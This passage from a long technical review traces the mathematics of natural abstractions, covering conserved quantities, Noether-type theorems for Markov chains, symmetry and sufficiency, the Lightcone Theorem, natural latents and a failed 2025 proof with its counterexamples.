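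Wentworth listed this kind of independence among the post's open problems, asking when separated parts of a system become independent given the conserved quantities, and whether chaos could be shown to erase information across space as well as over time. After a couple of years of work, he called his answers "still pretty incomplete". The 2022 claim had required much the same independence, because when the features are sums of local terms, distant parts are independent given H if they are independent given H under the base distribution.

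### Which details count as approximate

The explanation from chaos also depends on which description of the gas one uses. The entropy of the leading digits rises, but under exact mechanics the entropy of the full state does not. A very different observer might track other details and get a different distribution.

Wentworth replied that physical laws are mostly smooth over short times, which favours leading digits. For x = 1.731417, the first few digits of x are enough to find the first few digits of x², but finding later digits of x² requires both the early and later digits of x. He expected measurement to follow the same pattern, since it is hard to imagine a thermometer that measures the fifth binary digit of a temperature without the first four.

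Jeffrey Heninger replied in the comments with the example of an instrument that does something similar. An interferometer splits a laser beam, sends the halves along different paths and recombines them. The result depends on how far the difference in path length is from a whole number of wavelengths, but not on what that whole number is. The gravitational-wave detector LIGO uses this to measure changes of about 10^-19 metres in arms several kilometres long. Smoothness therefore makes leading digits easier to measure in most cases, but doesn't rule out observers who track something finer.

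Another commenter, davidad, raised the familiar problem that any single distribution is a Boltzmann distribution if the energy function can be chosen freely. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel answered that this does not extend to families of distributions, since not every family is exponential. The Cauchy chain is an example of a non-exponential family.

### A possible route through local causal states

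An older conjecture might lead, without resampling, to a Gibbs distribution, in which the log probability is a sum of local terms. Shalizi (2003), in *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks*, studied how to forecast a network whose parts influence their neighbours at a limited speed. The past light-cone of a part at a given time contains its present value and everything that could have influenced it, and the future light-cone contains everything it could influence later. If influence moves one cell per step along a row, the past light-cone of a cell includes one cell now, three cells one step ago, five cells two steps ago, and so on.

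Shalizi grouped together all past light-cones that lead to the same forecast for the future light-cone, and called each group a local causal state. The local causal state is the smallest sufficient summary of the local past. He proved that the local states of the whole network at one time are enough to forecast its future as well as possible. He also proved that each state is independent of the earlier states in its past light-cone, given the states of the same part and its neighbours one step before.

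He made the stronger conjecture that the local causal states form a Markov random field in space and time. Two neighbouring parts may still be informative about each other because they share recent causes. Parts further apart can only share earlier causes, whose influence the states one step before should already screen off. Shalizi admitted that this reasoning was "not really rigorous". The states had formed a Markov field in every discrete system on a regular grid that researchers had checked.

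If the conjecture holds, the Hammersley-Clifford theorem might show that the field's distribution is a product of local factors, and so a Gibbs distribution. But the theorem needs a condition such as a safe symbol, and local causal states may not meet it. Shalizi's results limit which states can occur side by side, since a neighbour's state and the newly visible observations determine a part's state. The hexagon shows that under such limits, a Markov-like distribution may not be a product of local factors.

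Even with a safe symbol, the theorem would show only that the distribution is a product of local factors, not that it depends on the high-level variables through a few multipliers. In the relay example, the distribution of the meter readings is already such a product for every F, but it has no short list of features.

By the end of 2025, Wentworth still had no general maximum-entropy theorem. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) still uses the gas as its main example, but it relies on the Telephone Theorem and natural latents for the general case. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for natural latents do not require an exponential form.

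The update also lists the open problem of sampling the low-level details efficiently given the high-level summary, which the 2022 formula was partly meant to solve. Knowing everything that matters at long distances is not enough to sample even a small region, because one must first sample realistic values for its boundary. Wentworth says he does not know how to do that either.

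## 2023: conserved quantities and symmetries

In February 2023, about a month before Lang, Chan and Jenner reported that the maximum-entropy proof was wrong, *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* added a last link to the chain. Its argument has five steps:

1. Interactions eventually destroy any information that they do not conserve perfectly.
2. What is left has the maximum-entropy distribution for the given conserved quantities.
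3. Maximum-entropy distributions are usually exponential families, so the conserved quantities act as sufficient statistics.
4. Conversely, every sufficient statistic "probably" corresponds to a set of conserved quantities in the system that produces the distribution.
5. By Noether's theorem, conserved quantities correspond to symmetries. The author adds that the theorem itself is specific to classical mechanics, "but a similar principle seems to hold generally".

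Step 1 is the Telephone slogan, which is only roughly true. Step 2 is the claim Wentworth had tried to prove, which the author found intuitively obvious but hard to prove in general. Steps 4 and 5 are new.

The author preferred symmetry because it suits everyday objects. For a flower, it is easier to list the changes after which one should still recognise it than to say which information is conserved. These changes include moving it, looking at it from another angle, letting it bloom or wilt, and replacing all its molecules. The concept is then whatever stays the same under these changes. The author considered this much the same as Wentworth's redundant information, except that it compares many views of one object instead of many objects of one kind.

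Some machine-learning methods already work this way. Engineers rotate or crop an image, then train a neural network to represent the original and the altered version by similar lists of numbers. But they have to choose the alterations. The author wondered whether a sufficiently general learner could do without hand-picked alterations by noticing that a simple reversible change turns one image into the other, but did not say what counts as simple. Some restriction is necessary because, for any two images, there is a reversible change that swaps them and leaves all other images alone.

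### What Noether's theorem covers

Emmy Noether published her theorem in 1918. It applies to systems whose laws come from an action. Physicists describe such a system by a function L, the Lagrangian, which is usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. The action of a path is the total of L over time, and the system follows a path whose action does not change, to first order, when one varies the path slightly. For a position q with velocity q̇, this gives the equation of motion

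d/dt (∂L/∂q̇) = ∂L/∂q.

For a puck of mass m at position q on a level, frictionless table, the Lagrangian is L = ½mq̇². Shifting the puck sideways doesn't change L, so ∂L/∂q is zero and the momentum mq̇ stays constant. On a sloping table, L also depends on q, so the momentum changes. Similarly, symmetry under rotation conserves angular momentum, and symmetry under shifts in time conserves energy.

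Noether's theorem requires a continuous symmetry, one that can be applied in arbitrarily small steps. It gives no conserved quantity for mirror reflection, which can't be applied in part. The symmetry must also be a symmetry of the action, not just of the equations of motion. For example, the equation of motion for a puck slowed by friction doesn't change over time, but the puck's kinetic energy falls. *Noether's Theorem for Dissipative Quantum Dynamical Semigroups* (Gough, Ratiu and Smolyanov, 2014) mentions a widespread belief that the theorem does not apply to systems that lose energy in this way. Natural abstractions concern noisy systems, so step 5 needs a different theorem.

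### A version for random processes

In *A Noether Theorem for Markov Processes*, Baez and Fong (2012) proved an analogue of Noether's theorem for Markov processes. They modelled it on a quantum version of the theorem, which is easy to prove but, as they note, somewhat removed from the original.

Let O be an observable, which assigns a number Oᵢ to each state i. Let Uᵢⱼ be the probability that a Markov chain in state j moves to state i in one step. If we write O as a matrix with the numbers Oᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the theorem states that

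OU = UO

exactly when the averages of O and O² stay constant for every starting distribution. Matrices with this property are said to commute. For a process in continuous time, the generator H, a matrix of transition rates, takes the place of U.

The entries of OU − UO are (Oᵢ − Oⱼ)Uᵢⱼ. They are all zero exactly when O has the same value at both ends of every possible transition, which is the definition of "conserved quantity" used from the start.

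An example in the lecture notes *networks 11* shows that a constant average of O does not guarantee that O is conserved. A chain has states 0, 1 and 2, and O is the number of the state. States 0 and 2 never change, while state 1 moves to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Starting from state 1, O always changes, but its average is 1 both before and after the step. The average of O² detects the change because it rises from 1 to 2.

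The proof uses the average squared change in O. For a chain that starts in state j, this is

Oⱼ² − 2Oⱼ E[O] + E[O²],

where the averages are taken one step later. If they are still Oⱼ and Oⱼ², the total is Oⱼ² − 2Oⱼ² + Oⱼ² = 0. A square is never negative, so O cannot change in any possible transition.

### Eigenvalue 1

A function of the state is an eigenfunction of the chain, with eigenvalue λ, if its expected value one step later is always λ times its current value. A conserved quantity has eigenvalue 1. The four-state chain from the discussion of Farrell's theorem, which stays in whichever pair it starts in, {A, B} or {C, D}, has four eigenfunctions.

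| Eigenvalue | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The first function is constant, and the second records the pair. The other two record the position within a pair, and their expected values shrink by 40 and 60 per cent at each step. Every function of the state is a weighted sum of these four, so forecasts of the distant future depend only on the pair.

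In the three-state chain, O has eigenvalue 1 but is not conserved. Gough and colleagues give a condition that rules this out in the quantum case. The condition also works for ordinary chains, where it requires some stationary distribution to give every state a positive probability. If the chain starts in that distribution, the average of O² does not change between steps, so the proof above applies. The three-state chain fails the condition because it never returns to state 1.

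That chain is also a small counterexample to the idea that only conserved quantities carry information far. If all three starting states are equally likely, the final state contains two thirds of a bit of information about the start, and this information is never lost. But transitions connect all three states, so only constants are conserved. The Telephone Theorem allows for this because its function fₙ may differ from one step to the next. Here O is the useful summary of the start, because the probability of ending in state 2 is O/2.

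Wentworth commented under the symmetry post that Baez and Fong's paper, which he had read a month or two before his resampling definition came together, was one of the ideas that led to it. He thought of conserved quantities as eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1, and of commuting with the transition matrix as the symmetry. He found it hard to choose dynamics whose conserved quantities would be the natural abstractions, and had not expected a standard sampling procedure to be the answer. In a finite system, resampling also meets the condition on stationary distributions, because it leaves P unchanged and P gives every possible state a positive probability.

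### A symmetry that changes probabilities

Noether's symmetries move a system from one state to another, as when the puck shifts sideways. In the Markov version, the corresponding operation changes the probabilities of the states instead. It multiplies the probability of each state i by exp(sOᵢ), for some number s, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If O is conserved, applying this operation before a step gives the same distribution as applying it afterwards.

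Now take a stationary distribution h. Changing its probabilities in this way gives another stationary distribution,

p(x | s) = h(x) exp(sO(x)) / Z(s).

As s varies, these distributions form an exponential family with O as its sufficient statistic. So a conserved quantity, a symmetry and a sufficient statistic do occur together here, and the derivation doesn't use maximum entropy. The four-state chain's stationary distributions, for example, have this exponential form.

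But this works for any conserved O because the family contains only the distributions that the operation produces. For a gas, the operation turns one canonical distribution into another. Like Farrell's theorem, this doesn't explain why the gas should have a canonical distribution.

### From symmetry to sufficiency

Statisticians also link symmetry to sufficiency, but without involving dynamics. Bloem-Reddy and Teh review this link in *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) and recommend Persi Diaconis's 1988 overview, *Sufficiency as Statistical Symmetry*.

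The symmetries must form a group, which is a set of reversible changes that contains the reverse of each change and the result of doing any two in turn. The orbit of a state is the set of states that these changes can turn it into. A maximal invariant is a function that has the same value for two states exactly when they are in the same orbit.

Suppose we know only that every member of the group leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Then any maximal invariant is sufficient, at least for compact groups, which include all finite groups and the rotations. *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (2024) traces this result to Farrell's 1962 paper. For a finite group, the result holds because all the states in an orbit must have equal probability, so once we know the orbit, we learn nothing more about the distribution from the exact state.

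Two examples:

- If the order of the readings doesn't matter, the group consists of all reorderings. The orbit of (2, 5, 5) also contains (5, 2, 5) and (5, 5, 2), each with probability 1/3 given the orbit. The unordered sample is therefore sufficient.
- If all directions are alike, the group consists of all rotations about the origin. The orbit of the vector (3, 4) is the circle of radius 5. Given the length, every direction is equally likely, so the length is sufficient.

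Neither example assumes that the readings or components are independent, and *KPD is a weak obstruction* uses the first for that reason.

Bloem-Reddy and Teh also prove a version for prediction, which comes closer to Wentworth's first definition of abstraction. Let Y be something we want to forecast from X. If changing X by any member of the group leaves the joint distribution of X and Y the same, then

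P[Y | X] = P[Y | M(X)],

where M is a maximal invariant. This is Wentworth's condition, with M as the summary. In the earlier example of two dice and a distant lamp, swapping the dice doesn't affect the lamp, so the unordered pair of faces is a valid summary. It has 21 possible values, however, while the smallest summary has two. To get down to two values, we would need a group that mixes all the rolls adding up to 8 or more, and to choose that group we would already have to know the summary.

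Symmetry therefore doesn't guarantee a small summary. An unordered sample of a million readings still contains a million numbers.

### When the equation holds

A statistic is sufficient relative to a family of distributions, a quantity is conserved under particular dynamics, and a symmetry belongs to a group of transformations. The three coincide when the dynamics apply randomly chosen members of the group and the family consists of all the stationary distributions of those dynamics.

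One example is a process that shuffles a row of readings. At each step, it picks two positions at random, possibly the same one twice, and swaps their contents. The conserved quantities are the functions of the unordered sample. The stationary distributions are exactly those in which every ordering of the same readings is equally likely, and the unordered sample is sufficient for them. It is also the maximal invariant for the group of reorderings.

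A random walk on a ring has a symmetry but no corresponding conserved quantity. Suppose a counter on a ring of 1,000 places stays put with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves one place left or right with equal probability. Rotating the ring leaves these rules unchanged, but the counter can reach every place, so only constants are conserved. A puck sliding around a frictionless circular track has the same symmetry and does conserve angular momentum. The puck's state includes its velocity and its laws come from an action, neither of which is true of the counter.

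In the four-state chain, by contrast, the pair is conserved and sufficient, but the chain's four probabilities of moving between states are all different, so any relabelling of the states changes the rules. The chain has only the probability-changing symmetry of Baez and Fong. Bloem-Reddy and Teh likewise note that some sufficient statistics do not correspond to any group.

Step 4 of the post's argument, from sufficient statistics to conserved quantities, is always true and provides no information about the world if we can choose the dynamics after seeing the statistic. For any sufficient statistic T, we can define dynamics that conserve T by repeatedly discarding the data and redrawing them from their distribution given T. These dynamics also leave every distribution in the family unchanged.

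If step 4 refers to the dynamics of the real system, it can be false. Suppose a machine tosses ten coins every minute, always with the same unknown bias. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic for the bias, but it varies from one minute to the next. The bias stays the same, and the number of heads only helps to estimate it. Wentworth's choice of resampling matters here because it fixes the dynamics before anyone knows what they will conserve.

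The flower fits none of these theorems well, because the permitted changes do not form a group. Some of them, such as wilting, cannot be reversed. A long series of small changes, each of which leaves the flower recognisable, can also turn it into compost. If we allowed every such series, the flower and the compost would be in the same orbit, and every invariant would have the same value for both. We need a quantity that small changes affect only slightly and that takes a very long time to disappear.

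### Nearly conserved quantities

One commenter on the post suggested that most large-scale properties are "conditionally conserved". A solid, for example, keeps its colour as long as its energy stays in a range where it neither changes phase nor transmutes into other elements. Mercury iodide is red at room temperature and turns yellow at about 127°C, when its crystal structure changes. The commenter was willing to bet that only such quantities are accessible at a distance, but had not managed to prove it. According to another comment, temporarily conserved quantities, such as phases of matter, support a much richer theory than permanent ones like energy, because they can change over time.

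We can make the idea precise by adding a small leak to the four-state chain. Suppose it now crosses to the other pair with probability 0.0005 at each step, whichever state it is in. Every state can then eventually reach every other, so only constants are conserved, and Baez and Fong's theorem treats the chain like any other that forgets its start. Let O be +1 in the pair AB and −1 in CD. Its expected value one step later is

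0.9995 × O + 0.0005 × (−O) = 0.999 × O,

so O has eigenvalue 0.999. After n steps its expected value is 0.999ⁿ times what it was at the start. It halves in ln 2 / (−ln 0.999) ≈ 693 steps and falls to 37 per cent, or 1/e, in about 1,000. The eigenvalues for the position within a pair stay close to 0.6 and 0.4. The table assumes that the two pairs are equally likely at the start.

| Steps | Share left at eigenvalue 0.6 | Share left at eigenvalue 0.999 | Bits left about the starting pair |
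|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.990 | 0.955 |
| 100 | less than 10^-20 | 0.905 | 0.724 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.00005 | about 10^-9 |

Between about 10 and a few hundred steps, the pair is almost the only useful information about the start. This is the kind of plateau that Lang, Chan and Jenner recommended looking for. The information falls faster than the average because, once small, it is proportional to the square of the share left.

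An eigenvalue close to 1 means little unless the length of the time step is given. A quantity with an eigenvalue of 0.999 per second has an eigenvalue of 0.94 per minute and 0.03 per hour. A quantity's importance depends on how slowly it fades compared with everything else and whether it lasts as long as the forecast requires.

### Broken symmetry and colour

Both comments connect long-lived quantities with spontaneously broken symmetry, which occurs when a system settles into one of several states that its laws treat alike. In the cold magnet from the discussion of resampling, for example, the laws do not distinguish up from down, but most spins point one way. In a large but finite magnet, this direction lasts so long that its eigenvalue is only very slightly below 1.

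This reverses the role of symmetry in the flower example, where the concept is what stays the same under the permitted changes. In the magnet, the symmetry flips every spin, which preserves the number of disagreeing neighbours but changes the direction. If we kept only the invariants of this symmetry, we would lose the direction, which is the one bit that lasts.

Crystals also break a symmetry. The laws of physics are the same at every point in space, but a crystal's atoms sit in a regular pattern that only certain shifts, rotations and reflections leave unchanged. These make up its space group. The first commenter claimed that the space group uniquely determines which colours a material absorbs. That is too strong, because colour also depends on which atoms are present. Diamond and silicon have the same space group, but pure diamond is transparent and silicon is dark grey. The weaker claim,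 that a solid's colour lasts because its atoms and their arrangement last, doesn't require the space group alone to determine colour.

### Finding the slow quantities

The same commenter recommended the Koopman operator. For a deterministic rule, this operator takes any function of the present state and gives its value one step later. It is linear even if the rule is not, so one can study its eigenvalues much as one studies those of a noisy chain. For systems like the gas, however, exact mechanics preserves the average square of any function over a stationary distribution, so every eigenvalue has size 1 and no eigenfunction fades. Eigenvalues slightly below 1 appear only after one adds noise or uses a coarser description.

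Even when the slow quantities are easy to find, there may be no natural place to end the list. On the ring of 1,000 places, the eigenfunctions are waves that fit a whole number of times, k, around the ring, with eigenvalue

½ + ½ cos(2πk/1000).

The slowest waves take about 101,000 steps to fall to 37 per cent, the next slowest 25,000, and the next 11,000. Twenty waves have eigenvalues of at least 0.999. In the leaky four-state chain, a wide gap between the eigenvalues 0.999 and 0.6 separates the summary from the details. The ring has no such gap. An observer who needs a longer forecast keeps fewer waves.

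The ring's symmetry also makes the choice of waves ambiguous. Rotating a wave around the ring gives another wave with the same eigenvalue, so each k has two independent waves, and any weighted sum of the two fades at the same rate. Two observers could therefore agree on how much to remember about the counter's position but track different quantities, like the observers who combine a wheel's speed and temperature with different weights.

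## 2023 to 2026: natural latents and finite error bounds

The Telephone Theorem and the resampling argument both describe infinite limits, so they don't cover information such as a gear's rotation, which matters across a room but not across a galaxy. After Lang, Chan and Jenner raised this objection in March 2023, Wentworth tried two ways to get results at finite distances. He published the first, the Lightcone Theorem, in May 2023. He developed the second, natural latents, with David Lorell, and it has replaced most of the earlier mathematics.

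### The Lightcone Theorem

The Lightcone Theorem also uses resampling, but only for a fixed number of steps, T. We draw a starting state X⁰ from the distribution P of a network. At each step, we pick some variables with no direct links to one another and redraw each from its distribution given its neighbours. The final state X^T also has the distribution P, so we can treat X^T as the system to be explained and X⁰ as a hidden variable behind it. By the theorem, any regions of X^T at least 2T links apart are independent given X⁰.

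In the proof, each redraw uses only the neighbours' values and fresh random noise, so influence travels at most one link per step. A region's final state therefore depends only on X⁰ and on noise from fewer than T links away. Two regions at least 2T links apart share no noise, so they are independent given X⁰.

This result is exact for finite T, and the three-coloured hexagon does not contradict it. The hexagon's opposite sides became dependent after unlimited resampling, but the theorem applies to a hexagon only for T = 1, because no two of its corners are more than three links apart. On a ring of 600 corners, opposite corners are independent given X⁰ for up to 150 steps.

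T is hard to choose. If T is zero, X⁰ is just the whole system, which is useless as a summary. Increasing T erases more of the detail in X⁰, but then the theorem covers only regions that are further apart. The theorem also doesn't limit how much information about X⁰ survives T steps, so it can't show that the summary is small.

### Two conditions, measured in bits

Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents in late 2023, and considered the treatment of approximation a major piece that had been missing. The new definition doesn't mention distance. It starts from two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two patches of a gear, and a latent variable Λ, such as the gear's rotation speed. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

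- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are nearly independent given Λ. The error ε_med is the information they still share, I(X₁;X₂|Λ).
- Redundancy: we can nearly recover Λ with either part missing. The error ε_red is the larger of H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂).

The gear's rotation speed, to a suitable precision, comes close to satisfying both conditions for two patches of the gear. It doesn't for one patch and a distant star, because the star provides almost no information about the gear. The definition doesn't require a concept to matter everywhere, so the objection about galaxies no longer applies.

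If H(Λ|X₁) is low, some function of X₁ usually equals Λ, because the best guess of Λ from X₁ is wrong with a probability of at most half the conditional entropy in bits. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether this is so. A function of X₁ can also usually equal Λ when H(Λ|X₁) is high. If Λ is blank 99 per cent of the time and otherwise an unpredictable string of 1,000 bits, guessing "blank" is right 99 per cent of the time, but the conditional entropy is about 10 bits.

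With more than two parts, we can require each part alone to determine Λ (strong redundancy) or require only that the remaining parts determine Λ when any one is missing (weak redundancy). A single roll of a loaded die gives little idea of its bias, but 999 rolls out of 1,000 give a good estimate. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* suggests grouping the rolls into two batches of 500, either of which is enough to estimate the bias. Grouping also gives better error bounds, because the general bounds get worse as the number of parts grows.

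### Why two natural latents must agree

Suppose that Λ satisfies mediation exactly and that another variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy exactly. Then Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The parts X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal Λ′, Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if it is constant for each value of Λ. Therefore Λ determines Λ′.

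If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other, so they carry the same information. A natural latent is also the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, because every other variable that satisfies mediation determines it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy.

The same conclusion follows from weak redundancy when there are many parts. Given Λ, the parts are independent, so we can change them one at a time to reach any possible combination. The other parts determine Λ′, so no single change affects it, and it is the same for every combination.

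For approximate latents, Wentworth and Lorell proved in 2025 that

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Their proof manipulates diagrams, but a few inequalities are enough. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most what remains after we also learn X₁, plus what X₁ tells us:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ H(Λ′|X₁) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ).

The last term can't exceed the information that X₁ has about Λ′ and X₂ together. That information is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), plus whatever X₁ adds about Λ′ once we know X₂, which is at most H(Λ′|X₂). So

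H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂),

which gives the bound. It involves no limits and works for any number of bits, though it is useful only when the right side is smaller than the entropy of Λ′ itself.

### Two agents with the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who might be a person and an AI system. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, but may explain those probabilities with different latent variables, Λ^A and Λ^B, both of which must satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's without knowing which latent he uses.

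If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that Bob's latent determines it, because his satisfies mediation. The converse is also true. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, or he could use X₂. For Alice's guarantee to cover both cases, each part alone must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition. Wentworth's 2022 argument about minimal latents used the same trick, taking all the trees except one as an observer's latent.

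An agent who ignores the connection between X₁ and X₂ has a large ε_med, so the bound is too loose to constrain that agent's concepts. The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to agree exactly on their predictions. They must also divide the world into the same two parts, and the theorem doesn't specify how to choose that division.

Even where the guarantee holds, it means only that a translation exists. It may still be hard to find which of Bob's variables to translate and how to compute Alice's variable from it.

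### A coin in two batches of 1,000 flips

The 2025 paper's numerical example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority side in the first batch is easy to recover from the second, unless the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the remaining uncertainty as 0.058 bits.

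The theorem implies that the bias determines the majority side to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The longer form of the inequality halves this bound, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly, which makes one of the two redundancy errors zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

The majority side is redundant but a poor mediator. Two coins that land heads 60 and 95 per cent of the time have the same majority side, but their next batches will look quite different. The table compares the majority side with other summaries of the first batch. The redundancy error is how uncertain someone who sees only the second batch is about the summary.

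| Summary of the first batch | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant (no information) | 3.9 | 0 |
| Majority side | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| Share of heads, in ten equal ranges | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Exact number of heads | 0 | 6.1 |

The number of heads in the first batch satisfies only one of the two conditions for a natural latent. It is a sufficient statistic for the bias, so it keeps all 3.9 bits that the first batch provides about the second. But it also includes random variation that can't be inferred from the second batch. Someone who counts 612 heads in one batch can usually predict the count in the other to within about 40, but has little chance of guessing it exactly.

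Rounding the count weakens mediation somewhat but improves redundancy. None of the four summaries has small errors on both conditions. More flips don't change this much, because they improve the estimates from both batches equally. The best level of rounding becomes finer, but some coins will still be near the boundary between two ranges.

### Errors at a finite distance

Markov chains are a more direct example of how natural latents answer the finite-distance objection. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent wherever a chain has two timescales, so that over T steps one component of the state barely changes while the rest mixes thoroughly.

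The leaky four-state chain from the discussion of symmetry has this property. It mixes quickly within the pairs {A, B} and {C, D}, and crosses between them with probability 0.0005 per step. Let X₁ be the starting state, X₂ the state after T steps, and Λ the pair containing X₁. The table assumes that the chain starts in its stationary distribution, with the two pairs equally likely.

| Steps | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
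|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.045 |
| 100 | less than 10^-40 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.90 |

After one step, the pair misses some useful detail about the starting state. After 1,000 steps, the later state hardly reveals which pair the chain started in. Over a range of distances in between, both errors are small and the pair is a good natural latent. The Telephone Theorem's summary for this chain is empty because no information about the start survives in the infinite limit.

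### What is left of the older chain

Some of the older argument carries over to the new definition. For two parts and zero error, redundancy is the same as conservation under resampling. It is also the deterministic constraint of the Telephone Theorem, applied to two parts instead of an infinite sequence of Markov blankets.

The mediation condition is a form of the earlier sufficiency condition. If Λ is a function of X₁ and satisfies mediation exactly, then P[X₂ | X₁] = P[X₂ | Λ], which is Wentworth's 2020 definition of an abstraction. If Λ satisfies mediation only approximately, with error ε_med, it loses exactly ε_med bits of the information that X₁ has about X₂.

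Natural latents no longer require the exponential form. Suppose 2,000 instruments each read the same unknown whole number plus independent Cauchy noise. Either half of the instruments can locate the number with a standard error of about 0.045, so rounding the estimate almost always recovers it. Given the number, the two halves are independent. The number is therefore a nearly perfect natural latent, even though the Cauchy distributions have no short list of features that works for every value.

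Neither condition limits the latent's size, and the Telephone Theorem did not either. A natural latent also does not always exist. The coin with a noisy record has no exact natural latent, for the same reason that it has no minimal latent.

### Noisy latents

The definition above is the stricter, "deterministic" one. Wentworth and Lorell's first version, which they call a stochastic natural latent, has the same mediation condition but requires less of redundancy:

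I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε.

Each part must contain nearly all the information that the two parts together have about Λ, but even together they needn't determine Λ. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave the example of a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, depending on the temperature. If both change at about the same temperature, someone who has seen the mirror can learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but seeing both still doesn't reveal the exact temperature. The deterministic latent would be whether the temperature is above or below the point where both change.

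Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, because one can look for three observed variables, any two of which are nearly independent given the third. With the coin, a third batch of 1,000 flips can serve as the latent for the first two. Each of the three errors is then about 0.21 bits, for a total of 0.62. Using the bias itself as the latent gives a total error of 1 bit, because each batch adds half a bit to what the other reveals about the bias.

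But stochastic latents are not unique, because attaching any amount of unrelated noise to Λ leaves the conditions satisfied. Two observers' latents may therefore contain very different information. For this reason, Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a good stochastic latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one does too. This is easy to show when there is no error. The possible values of X₁ and X₂ then fall into separate blocks, X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent.

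### The failed proof of 2025

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 prize for a proof of the approximate case. In August they published their own proof, in which errors grow by a factor of at most about 9. It relied on an earlier result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which starts with a stochastic latent Λ that approximately meets both redundancy conditions and replaces it with one drawn using X₂ alone. The replacement meets one condition exactly by construction, and under the supposed theorem its error on the other is at most 9 times the original errors.

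The argument for this had three steps:

1. Replace Λ with a version that is usually blank and only occasionally shows Λ's value. This shrinks all the errors in the same proportion, so it seems enough to prove the result for tiny errors.
2. When two distributions are nearly identical, their relative entropy is approximately a squared distance between them.
3. Get from one distribution to the other in three short moves. The total distance is at most three times the length of one move, and squaring it gives the factor of 9.

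The second step fails because the approximation requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1 for each outcome, and making Λ mostly blank shrinks the probabilities without changing their ratio. For example, 0.2 and 0.1 might become 0.0002 and 0.0001, which are much closer together, but one is still twice the other. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found this flaw while working through the proof, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026).

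The theorem was false as well as unproven. Harwood and Gillen found a case where the error grew more than tenfold, and with Lorell's help they found others where it grows without limit. In comments posted while they were checking the counterexamples, Wentworth and Lorell gave a more than 80 per cent chance that this was "a fundamental and fatal flaw" for a large part of their theory. The counterexamples don't affect the two-agent theorem of 2025, because its proof doesn't use resampling.

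Wentworth and Lorell soon proved something weaker. Let Q be the distribution obtained by redrawing Λ from X₁ alone, S the one obtained by redrawing it from X₂ alone, and R the one obtained by doing the first and then the second. Writing D(P‖Q) for the relative entropy of P from Q, they showed that

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

So enforcing the two redundancy conditions one after the other keeps the distribution close to P. This doesn't restore the earlier claim, because a distribution can be close to P in this sense and still violate a redundancy condition by many times the original error. A follow-up in October 2025 replaced relative entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, and recovered the resampling result for that divergence.

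### What numerical searches found

Harwood and Gillen spent the following months trying to prove or refute the original conjecture. They began with simple deterministic latents that are always available. A constant has zero redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂). A copy of X₁ has zero mediation error and a redundancy error of H(X₁|X₂).

A fair coin and a record of it that is wrong 11 per cent of the time share 0.5 bits of information, and knowing either one leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the other. A constant latent and a latent that copies the coin or the record therefore both have a total error of 0.5 bits, and no deterministic latent has a lower total error.

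A noisy latent can have a lower total error than any deterministic one. If Λ matches the coin and the record 95 per cent of the time when they agree, and is heads or tails at random when they disagree, its mediation error is 0.070 bits and each redundancy error is 0.103 bits, for a total of about 0.275. The best deterministic latent has a total error 1.82 times as large.

The largest ratio that Harwood and Gillen found was also about this size. Searches over three-valued variables gave about 1.79, though the optimiser often got stuck there. They came close to a proof for two-valued variables whose values are equally likely, but had no promising approach to the general case.

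A general proof has to find the right deterministic latent. It can't just compare stochastic latents with a constant and a copy, which are always available but may both have large errors. One commenter considered two strings of 2k random bits whose first k bits are the same. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, but a constant and a copy each have an error of k bits.

### The computer-checked proof of 2026

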